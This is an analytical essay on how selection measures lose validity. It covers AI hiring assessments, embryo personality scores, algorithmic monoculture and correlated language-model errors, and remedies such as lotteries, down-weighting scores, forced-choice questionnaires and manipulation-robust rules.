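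In both studies, people described themselves as slightly more analytical under AI assessment than under human assessment. In a field test, the researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing platform Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. The researchers could not properly randomize applicants on the platform. A later experiment did use random assignment, and it included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. That group averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 under human assessment and 5.85 under AI assessment. Human assessment therefore also raised people's ratings, but by less than half as much as AI assessment did.

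In that experiment, 27% of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment. Some participants answered the questions twice, at least four days apart, once for an AI assessor and once for a human one. The researchers then imagined an employer that wanted an average above 6 out of 7, and counted the people who passed that mark only when answering for the AI. The participants were not applying for a real job, and no AI scored them.

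Much of the 27% could come from ordinary inconsistency. Judging by the means and test statistics that Goergen and colleagues report, each person's two answers differed a good deal. If answers varied that much but the assessor made no difference on average, a rough calculation suggests that about 20% of people would pass with the AI assessor and fail with the human one, and about as many would do the reverse. Changing the assessor produced larger shifts than keeping the same one, so the effect is real, but the 27% is a poor guide to how many people an employer would wrongly hire.

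Challenging people's beliefs about AI removed the effect. In one experiment, participants ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, and the ten best performers would earn a place in a research pool. Some first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and they then presented themselves much as people did for a human assessor. A stronger prompt, to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, reversed the effect. More people dropped out when they had to write something. In the first experiment, 196 left the writing group, compared with fewer than 30 in each of the other groups, so those who stayed may have been more willing to reconsider. Telling candidates that a human would make the final decision only weakened the effect.

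The experiments measured shifts in averages, so they don't show that candidates became more alike. If everyone claims to be 0.4 points more analytical, the differences between people stay the same. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) describes the self-presentations as "potentially more homogeneous", and University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) mentions a loss of diversity as a possible consequence.

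Answers would converge if intuitive people shifted the most, or if many people ended up near the top of the scale, which is plausible with averages close to 6 out of 7. Something similar happened among the Austrian applicants for teacher training, whose conscientiousness scores varied less when admission was at stake. Even then, the applicants' descriptions of themselves have become more alike, but the people the employer hires may think as differently as ever.

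### Tests that reward fitting in

Some hiring tests are designed to reward applicants for resembling current employees. The company pymetrics had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics then built a scoring program for each client. The program learned to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database by how they played, and applicants scored well if they played like the employees. Resemblance may be a reasonable stand-in for good work if the employer picks its best people as examples, but an able applicant who plays differently from all of them will score badly.

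A personality test can also reward conformity without anyone intending it. Embryo selection illustrates this well because the candidates cannot fake their results. IVF patients may have several embryos to choose from, and a laboratory can give each one a genetic score for a trait. The score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants. Researchers estimate those effects from adults who have provided DNA and answered a questionnaire, so an embryo's score depends on how those adults answered.

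One objection to selecting embryos for extraversion is that people who give socially approved answers tend to score higher on personality questionnaires. If the tendency to give such answers is partly inherited, a genetic score for extraversion will include some variants for that tendency. Parents who hoped for an outgoing child might instead get one who is inclined to give approved answers.

A small contamination in the score can shift an unwanted trait by more than its share of the variance suggests. Suppose that 80% of the variance in the genetic score comes from real sociability and 20% from social desirability, an unrelated tendency to give approved answers. An embryo that scores 1 SD higher than another will on average be 0.89 SD higher in the inherited part of sociability and 0.45 SD higher in the inherited part of social desirability, so the unwanted shift is about half as large as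 the wanted one.

People who make this objection also doubt that extraversion is a single thing. They rely on a test from twin research, the common pathway model, which assumes that genes and environment influence an underlying trait and that only this trait makes the answers to different questions correlate. If so, genes and environment should affect the answers in the same proportions. But if genes mainly link enjoying parties with talking a lot, while upbringing mainly links talking a lot with taking charge, no single trait can explain all three answers, and selecting on their total may change any mixture of them. They argue that IQ tests fit the model more consistently than personality questionnaires do, so selecting for IQ is safer.

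The common pathway test can't settle the matter alone. A questionnaire that measured only social desirability could pass it perfectly, because a single trait would explain all the answers. A score that fails the test can still be useful for selection. Dairy breeders select on an index that combines several traits, and it works because they know what they put into it. Selection is harder for the parents because they don't know what is in the score.

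The objectors argue that this is mismeasurement, not Goodhart's law. They are right in Goodhart's own sense, because the questionnaire was contaminated before anyone selected by it, and its validity may not have changed since. Manheim and Garrabrant's wider definition would include it as a regressional failure. The distinction matters in practice. Selecting less strongly is a sensible precaution when extreme values of a trait are harmful, but it does not correct for contamination, because the ratio of unwanted to wanted change is the same however strongly the parents select.

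Defenders of selection suggest that researchers could look for variants that raise extraversion without raising social desirability, and leave out the rest. This would work in principle, but it needs a separate measure of social desirability, and the existing scales also pick up real emotional stability and conscientiousness. Defenders also suggest that parents could select for disagreeableness at the same time, to cancel out the wish to please. That might help, but it would also make the child more disagreeable, and the agreeableness score comes from the same kind of questionnaire.

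A third reply is that personality has a general factor too, so it is arbitrary to call IQ real and personality not. People who report one favourable trait do tend to report others, but a habit of giving approved answers would also produce such a factor by raising all the favourable scores together. The best reply is probably that researchers could build a better measure of personality. The objection applies to scores based on today's questionnaires, not to every possible score.

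For now, the scores are weak, which limits both the benefit and the damage. Parents choose between siblings, so the scores need to be accurate within families. Accuracy in the general population can overstate this, because part of it may reflect differences between families, such as ancestry or the parents' circumstances. Suppose a personality score correlates at 0.1 with the trait among siblings. The highest-scoring of five embryos would average 1.16 SD above the family average on the score, but only about 0.12 SD above it on the trait. If every family chose this way, more than 99% of the trait's variation among siblings would remain. Even with a correlation of 0.4, 91% would remain.

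A better score would move the average much more than it narrowed the range. If most parents wanted the same kind of child, the population could shift in that direction over several generations. Anomaly and colleagues (2020), in *Great Minds Think Different*, point out that what is best for each child can conflict with what is good for everyone. For instance, a society may need some unusually cautious or hard-to-please people, although few parents would ask for such a child. Anomaly and colleagues would still generally leave the choice to informed parents, and would prefer a few simple rules to detailed control.

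### When employers share an assessor

Even an ordinary test could make a workforce more alike if every employer used it. Suppose ten employers each hire the top 10% of their own applicants. If they all use the same test, their hires will tend to share the irrelevant knack it rewards, averaging 1.52 SD above normal. If each employer uses a different test that rewards a different knack, the whole workforce will average only 0.15 SD above normal in each knack.

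Sharing an assessor can also lower the quality of the people hired. Researchers call this sharing algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields in which every plant is vulnerable to the same disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even without a sudden, widespread failure of that kind. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same list.

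A small example shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. For a human evaluator, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. The algorithm is slightly more accurate because each wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.46. It puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a human. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

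| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 2.242 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both switch, each gets 2.236 instead of 2.242. The firm that hires second now has to take the second name on the same list, which may be wrong, whereas a separate evaluator would have given it an independent opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

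The loss in the example is about 0.25%, and a much better algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

Critics of monoculture usually have a broader argument in mind, which concerns the candidates as well as the firms:

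1. Many employers use the same assessor, or very similar ones.
2. Similar assessors misjudge the same candidates.
3. A candidate whom one employer wrongly rejects will therefore meet the same rejection elsewhere.
4. These repeated rejections leave more people without work, or give the jobs to worse or less varied workers.
5. So employers should use different assessors.

There is good evidence that many employers share an assessment supplier. Between December 2018 and December 2022, pymetrics screened about 4.2 million applications for 156 employers. Twelve of its games were the same for every position, and 42 of its scoring programs served more than one company. Other employers now use language models, and whether those amount to a single assessor depends on how much the models agree.

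### Do language models share their mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

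Random choice is a very low standard because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so even two students who had never met would agree more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared these ratings with their own. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because any mistake in them would look like an error shared by all the models.

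*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. But the human figures come from other research, and the correlation depends heavily on the questions, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

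Numerical estimates are better evidence, since the right answer involves no luck. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough estimates of quantities. Across four sets of questions, the correlation between different models' errors ranged from 0.37 to 0.60. If the models' biases had been unrelated, averaging 15 models should have cut the bias to about a quarter of its size, but in two of the sets it hardly reduced the bias at all.

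Correlations of this size remove much of the benefit an employer gets from adding assessors. Suppose ten assessors each have a validity of 0.5. Their average score has a validity of 0.88 if their errors are independent, but only 0.59 if the errors correlate at 0.6.

Some models' errors correlate much more strongly than others'. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), errors within one cluster of models correlated at 0.90 on average over 62 tasks, but Claude's and Gemini's errors correlated at only 0.12. In the forecasting study, the figure for Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The correlation evidently depends on the task and on how researchers define an error, so a figure from one setting doesn't transfer to hiring.

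Correlations between pairs of assessors can also fail to show how often all of them are wrong at once, which is what matters most to a rejected candidate. Suppose three assessors each misjudge half the candidates, and knowing whether one is wrong about a candidate doesn't help predict whether a second is. All three might still misjudge the same candidate a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while the correlations between pairs would predict 2.3%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its 95% interval is 3.0%. A faulty answer key could also make every model appear to fail on the same problem.

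Models may also produce similar writing, which matters when candidates use them to write applications. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the paper reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. A sculptor and a pickpocket were both more common than the weaver, and many other images appeared less often.

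Their more serious criticism is about the comparison. The 2025 study counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which score close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when they expressed different ideas. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But the 2025 study didn't ask people to write metaphors, and people might often choose rivers too. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) makes the same point about measures of AI output in general.

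*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks resembled one another substantially more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in structure. Applicants who let a chatbot describe them will therefore probably sound more alike, even if they use different chatbots. They can partly avoid this by changing the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably made answers more varied.

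### What repeated rejection shows

In the pymetrics data, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten. Employers typically reject such applicants without a human looking at them. The programs turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If every application had carried that risk independently, only about one person in 6,000 would have been turned down all ten times. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that being rejected everywhere, which they call systemic rejection, is more common than chance predicts.

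But agreement above chance doesn't show that the programs share mistakes. Good assessors agree because they all measure the same goal, so a weak applicant will do badly with each of them. If ten assessors had a validity of 0.5 and completely independent errors, and each turned down 41.8% of applicants, all ten would reject the same 1.2% or so, about 75 times as many as chance predicts. For all ten to reject the same 4%, their scores would have to correlate at about 0.43 instead of 0.25. Shared games could easily produce that higher correlation, but so could more accurate programs, or weak applicants who keep applying because nobody has hired them.

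Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and found that the pattern of rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker support than it appears, because such studies use invented applicants with comparable qualifications to isolate the effect of a name, so employers had little reason to agree about who was better.

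The researchers reran the programs on people's stored games and found that every applicant would have received at least one recommendation by applying everywhere. With more realistic behaviour, applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) come closer to separating shared judgement from shared bias in *Monocultural Biases*. They asked ten language models to choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied the race, gender and age suggested by one applicant's name and graduation date. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. After post-training, the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose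 from 5.6% to 17.3%.

Most of that rise came from closer agreement about applicants regardless of race, gender and age, and the post-trained models gave more weight to how well qualifications matched the job. The design exaggerates exclusion because one of the two applicants must be rejected in each comparison, so even ten perfect judges, who would always agree, would "exclude" half of all applicants.

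The age results are harder to dismiss. The models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, although both groups had the same qualifications. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. Here the models do seem to share a mistake, which an older applicant could not avoid by applying to an employer that uses a different model.

### Who loses from monoculture

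Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture does not put more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100 candidates, ten people will have no job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next candidate on its list, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all.

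Firms that assess candidates differently can reject the same person just as persistently as firms that share an assessment. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they will hire C and A, and B will again get no job. Under a shared ranking, a candidate who moved up from the bottom would get a job.

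Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had picked applicants at random. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so 30 people missed out whichever models the firms used. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the same few people received most of the offers and could choose among them.

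Among the arrangements that used language models, the firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models agreed with one another more than a random set did, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost variety.

The fixed number of jobs is a strong answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but a weaker answer to concerns about who goes without work. If every model underrates older applicants, the people without jobs will be older, even though their total number is unchanged. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can shut out a whole group when the shared algorithm is extremely biased, but note that different algorithms can also shut out a group even if none of them ranks its members last. They add that bias is easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm.

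Applicants have more reason to game a test that every employer uses than a test that only one uses. But when employers use different tests, an applicant may do better by learning the tricks of one employer's test than by becoming a better worker. A shared score that averages many different tests would discourage both kinds of gaming, as long as real improvement raises the average more than tricks do.

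Hedden and Raghavan find the loss of information more troubling. They simulated 1,000 candidates and firms with fairly accurate but imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate. Firms did best when they shared a score that averaged all the independent estimates. The harm therefore comes from relying on only one estimate, and employers could share an assessor without that harm if it combined many. Someone would have to pay for all those estimates, though, and the gain would be smaller for language models with correlated errors.

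The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling concerns candidates about whom employers know little. If the first few people of some unusual background happen to do badly, a shared system will rank the next ones low, nobody will hire them, and no new evidence will correct the ranking. The workforce will then stay like the people employers already know. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, the results more often failed to reveal which option was better. Separate groups with their own records did better, because bad luck in one group did not put off the others. But this advantage appeared only in the groups' combined evidence, which no single group saw, so employers would benefit only if somebody collected and compared the records.

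## What keeps a selection criterion valid

Sharing records would help employers notice that a test misjudges some people, but it would not stop applicants from faking or prevent coaching firms from learning the test. These failures have different causes, so no single remedy fixes them all, and fixing one can make another worse.

| Remedy | Failure it treats | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
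| Lottery among high scorers | Very large errors at the top, gaming for extra points | Weaker candidates on average | Calculation |
| Less weight on the measure | Gaming | Unused information | Economic theory |
| Forced-choice questions and warnings | Faking | The test may measure something else | Reviews and experiments |
| Rules that allow for gaming | Gaming | Experiments on how people respond | One large field experiment |
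| A second measure kept for checking | Unnoticed loss of validity | Less accurate selection | School tests |
| New estimates of validity | Changes in the candidates | Years of records | Dairy cattle |
| Combining measures | Ordinary error | More scores to game | Hiring studies |
| Secrecy | Gaming | Unfairness to candidates | The same field experiment |

### Choosing less strictly

An employer that distrusts the top of its ranking can set a pass mark and draw lots among everyone who reaches it. In the running example, easing the pass mark has a definite price:

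| Employer draws 100 people from | Average gain in the goal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% (no lottery) | 0.88 SD | none |
| Top 20% | 0.70 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Top 30% | 0.58 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Top 50% | 0.40 SD | 0.48 SD |

If the errors are normal and nobody games the test, the employer gets nothing in return for using the lottery. It protects against errors that the employer doesn't know about.

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a similar rule for AI systems, which she called a quantilizer. The system picks at random from the top-scoring share q of some ordinary set of actions, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if the system picked at random from the whole set, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor, whatever the errors in the scores.

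Suppose one applicant in 1,000 would ruin the business and also gets an enormous score. An employer that fills a single job with the top scorer of 1,000 applicants will hire such a person about 63% of the time. Drawing at random from the top 10% cuts the risk to at most 1%. Random drawing also protects against heavy-tailed errors. With the marking fault described earlier, hiring the top 0.1% brought a gain of less than 0.1 SD, but drawing the same number of people at random from the top 1% would bring a gain of 1.22 SD. Without the fault, drawing at random would reduce the gain by 0.35 SD.

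Taylor's guarantee assumes that the set of candidates stays the same, so it doesn't cover applicants who learn the pass mark and fake their answers to reach it. A lottery among those who pass may discourage faking by making a pass worth less. In the earlier example, one applicant in ten adds 2 SD by faking. If the questionnaire has a validity of 0.20 when answered honestly, hiring the top 10% brings a gain of 0.24 SD. Drawing lots among the top 20% lowers the gain to 0.22 SD if people fake as before, but raises it to 0.28 SD if all the fakers answer honestly. The lottery matches the original gain if about four in ten fakers start answering honestly. Whether halving a passing applicant's chance of being hired would persuade that many is an open question.

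A pass mark also gives people a target. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, expects salespeople with a fixed sales target to alienate fewer customers than those who earn more for every sale, but notes that a fixed target still gives them a reason to cheat if they fall short. He also describes how airlines, once they had to log crews' working hours, tried to schedule crews as close to the legal limit as possible.

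### Giving the measure less weight

Frankel and Kartik recommend giving a score less weight than its apparent validity would justify, because in their model people game a score less when less depends on it.

Suppose the goal has an SD of 1 and gaming ability is unrelated to it. With weight w (the decision moves by w for each extra point on the score), the average squared error of the decision is

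(1 − w)² + K × w⁴

where K is the variance that gaming adds to the scores at full weight. The first term is the cost of using the score too little, and the second is the cost of the gaming that the weight provokes. With K at 0.87, the model gives results close to Frankel and Kartik's own illustration:

| How the selector sets the weight | Weight | Validity of the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
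| From data collected before anyone had a reason to game | 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| By re-estimating until the weight fits the data it produces | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| By committing to the best weight in advance | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement comes from recognizing that people game the score. The final step is small but surprising, because the selector deliberately ignores some of the information in the data. At a weight of 0.70, the selector makes the best use of the scores it receives, so lowering the weight slightly barely reduces accuracy. But it immediately reduces gaming, which makes everyone's score more informative.

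Commitment matters because a selector who looks only at the latest data will want to raise the lower weight. Once people game less, the best weight for the scores is about 0.75. Applicants who expect the selector to raise the weight will go on gaming, and it ends up back at 0.70. Competition also creates pressure to raise the weight. A bank that underuses credit scores while its rivals use them fully will make worse loans, so Frankel and Kartik suggest that banks might need government intervention to hold the weight down.

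An employer that hires the top 10% on one test can't use this remedy directly, because multiplying every mark by 0.61 leaves the ranking unchanged. It would have to give more weight to other measures or add a lottery. Relying more on other measures can also hurt some candidates, such as the newcomers on Freelancer.com who had no reputation yet. In the model, all effort to raise a score counts as gaming. If some applicants respond to a test by learning the trade, giving the test less weight discourages that learning too.

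### Making answers harder to fake

A forced-choice questionnaire asks people to choose between statements that are about equally flattering, such as "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm under pressure". Applicants can't claim every virtue, which limits how much they can fake.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) pooled 82 samples and compared the results with earlier reviews of ordinary questionnaires. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher real applicants scored than people with less reason to fake. The forced-choice figures are for the quasi-ipsative format, in which a higher score on one trait doesn't have to lower the others.

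| Trait | Ordinary questionnaires | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The format seems to work for every trait except conscientiousness, which is usually the one employers want most. This is probably because two statements can be equally flattering in general while one is more useful for getting a job. An applicant for an accounting job, for example, can guess that the employer cares more about finishing work than about staying calm. The conscientiousness figure covers 93,840 people in only nine samples, so a few very large samples probably dominate it, but conscientiousness scores also rose in experiments that told people to fake.

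Purely ipsative questionnaires show less inflation in applicants' conscientiousness scores (0.15 SD, from only 912 people). However, they score each trait relative to the same person's other traits. Someone who is careless but even less sociable could score high on conscientiousness, and the employer couldn't tell her from someone who is very careful. These questionnaires are harder to fake partly because they no longer measure how applicants compare with one another, which is what the employer needs to know.

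Martínez and Salgado cite reviews, some co-written by Salgado, in which quasi-ipsative questionnaires predicted job performance better than ordinary ones. These reviews are more relevant than lower averages, which don't prove that a test predicts better.

Warning applicants against faking is easier than rewriting the test. Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, asked Canadian military trainees to answer a questionnaire as if they were applying to join. Some saw the usual short warning that the forces would verify answers and disqualify liars. Others saw a detailed warning that the test could detect faking, recruiters might call their references, and they might have to defend each answer to an officer. The detailed warning lowered the average conscientiousness score from 3.80 to 3.58 on a five-point scale, or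 roughly half a standard deviation. Appeals to morality and to the trainees' long-term interests made no significant difference.

The study also had a group without a warning, but those trainees weren't pretending to apply, and the researchers had asked them to answer honestly. They had no reason to fake, and they averaged 3.77. The detailed warning pushed scores below that average, so it may have made some trainees understate their qualities. Nobody in the study had a job at stake, and because the researchers gave each of the 13 classes a single version of the instructions, differences between classes could explain part of the result.

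Feeney and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which warnings against faking reduced it by 30% to 50%, and others in which they did much less. Warnings lose their effect when the same applicants see them again. A warning also makes the questionnaire harder to complete, especially for people with lower cognitive ability, so the personality test can end up partly measuring intelligence.

Employers could instead try to find the faked answers afterwards. In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) developed a statistical model that uses each answer and its response time to classify the answer as honest, partly faked or wholly faked. They applied it to 1,824 people in a job application setting. Classifying each answer separately is sensible, since a punctual applicant has no need to lie about punctuality. But earlier findings conflict on whether people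 answer faster or slower when they fake, so response times are an uncertain guide. Employers would also need to know whether the corrected scores predict job performance better than the original ones, since older corrections for social desirability did not improve prediction.

### Rules that allow for gaming

A selector who knows how easily people can change each behaviour can design the rule to account for this. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this idea with 1,557 people in Nairobi, using a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated the ones Kenyan lenders use to collect similar data and decide on small loans.

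The researchers began by recording ordinary phone use. They then paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour at a time, for example by offering 12 shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during working hours. People also differed in how easily they could change what they did, with those at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as those at the 10th. The researchers used these results to predict how people would respond to any rule:

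behaviour under the rule = natural behaviour + weight on the behaviour / cost of changing it

The manipulation-robust method sets the weights to fit best after people have responded to them, whereas a standard method fits them to natural behaviour. When predicting income, the robust method reduced the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%.

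In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income, for instance, or were intelligent. Some knew only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the exact rule and had a calculator to work out their earnings. The table gives the typical error in the payments, across all the characteristics:

| | Standard rule | Manipulation-robust rule |
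|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody gamed | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, when disclosed, did 9.3% worse than the secret standard rule and about 11% worse than its own secret version. If nobody gamed, the robust rule had a slightly larger expected error than the standard rule.

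This is unusually direct evidence that a selector can measure gaming in advance and reduce the damage. But it doesn't show that either rule would choose people well. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence. If it predicted the other characteristics equally badly, paying everyone the same amount would have given a typical error of about $3.70, which is smaller than the error of either disclosed rule. Some of the robust rule's advantage may also come from anticipating that everybody's behaviour would shift, which matters for the size of a payment but not for a ranking.

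Like Frankel and Kartik's model, the method doesn't cover behaviour that improves the goal, such as studying for an exam.

### Checking one measure against another

An employer can make lost validity easier to detect by giving applicants a second test and leaving the result out of its decisions. It then has both scores for everyone who applied, including the people it turned away.

If both tests have a validity of 0.5 and unrelated errors, their scores will correlate at 0.25 among all applicants. If coaching cuts the validity of the first test to 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the employer needs about 1,450 applicants from before the coaching and as many from after it. Checking the prediction line instead would take nearly 2,000 hires in each period, or nearly 20,000 applicants at a selection ratio of 10%.

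The second test must differ in kind from the first. If both use multiple-choice questions and applicants learn a trick that works on either, the correlation between their scores may rise while both tests get worse. A national test with no consequences provided a suitable check in Kentucky, where reading scores rose sharply on the state test that determined rewards for schools but did not rise at all on the national one.

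Keeping a second test out of the decision, as a check, reduces the gain from selection. Two such tests have a combined validity of 0.63, so using both would raise the gain from hiring the top 10% from 0.88 SD to 1.11 SD. The employer can reduce this loss by withholding the second score for only a random sample of applicants and using it for the rest. Applicants may not try hard on a test that they know doesn't count, and the people in charge may start using it for decisions. Manheim describes a British reading test for young children that experts designed to find pupils who needed help, but that was soon used to grade teachers and schools.

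A check of this kind can show that something has changed but not what the validity is now. To measure current validity, the employer has to compare its present applicants' scores with their later work. The cleanest way is to hire a few people at random. If an employer filled five of its 100 jobs a year at random from all applicants, its average gain would fall by 0.04 SD. But after ten years it would have only 50 such workers, and the 95% interval around an estimated validity of 0.5 would run from 0.26 to 0.68. The estimate would also describe applicants from all ten years rather than the latest ones. Employers that use the same test could get a more precise and current estimate by pooling their random hires.

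Re-estimation works well for dairy breeders because cows don't change their behaviour in response to a new index, as people can. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a selector who re-estimates the rule each time from the latest behaviour. The rule kept alternating between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to change, and never settled. Each version fitted the data it came from and then failed in use. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, a simulated selector who kept all the past data did approach a stable rule, but only after announcing more than a thousand rules. The researchers chose both examples to show how badly retraining can go, so they aren't typical, but they do show that a rule that fits last year's applicants well may still fail on the next ones.

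### Combining measures

Combining measures is the best way to reduce ordinary error, provided their errors differ. If the errors of the two tests correlate at 0.6, their combined validity is only 0.54, compared with 0.63 if the errors are uncorrelated. A second test of the same kind may therefore add little.

The effect of combining tests on gaming also depends on what the tests have in common. A trick that adds 1 SD to only one of two tests adds 0.63 SD to the combined score. If the trick works equally well on both, it adds 1.26 SD, because averaging reduces the tests' unrelated errors but not the trick's effect. Manheim similarly points out that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't prevent cheating if they can cheat on every test.

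Adding measures can also cover parts of the goal that selectors had left out. Dairy breeders did this when they added fertility to an index dominated by milk. Leaving art out of a school's assessment amounts to giving art a weight of zero, and even a crude measure can be better than that. But each new measure makes selection more complex, because it needs its own defence against gaming and may make it harder for people to see what the selector wants from them.

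### Secrecy and the right to know

People can't easily game a rule they don't know. In a study in Kenya, participants who knew what an app was trying to guess but not the rule it used often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. When the standard rule was kept secret, it performed almost as well as the researchers expected it to if nobody gamed it.

The protection from secrecy tends to weaken over time, because applicants compare results and each decision reveals something about the rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards. He worked out the lender's rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Manheim considers secrecy most useful for a measure that the selector uses once and then replaces, as examiners do when they write new questions every year. Staff who know the rule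 can also leak it, or favour people they like without anyone being able to tell.

Secrecy also hurts honest candidates. An applicant who doesn't know why an employer rejected her can't correct a mistake in her record or challenge an irrelevant criterion. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them, so complete secrecy may be illegal.

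Secrecy does not always protect a test's validity. Coaching distorts the ranking when only some applicants can pay for it, but not when everyone gains equally. Publishing the information that coaching firms sell can therefore make a test fairer and slightly more valid. But publishing makes the test less fair and less valid when it mainly helps people who are unusually good at gaming it.

Employers can reasonably compromise by publishing what they are looking for, what kinds of evidence they use and roughly how much each counts, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them often. Applicants can then prepare by learning the trade but not by memorising answers. This works for knowledge tests, but personality questionnaires are harder to protect, because an applicant who knows that the employer wants conscientious people already knows most of what she needs to fake her answers.

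Randomness raises a similar conflict. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study rejected random rules on the grounds that people should know how a selector evaluates them. That is a good objection to secretly varying the weights between applicants, but a weaker one to a lottery with a published pass mark. Applicants in such a lottery can know the rule and their odds, even though two equally good people may get different results.
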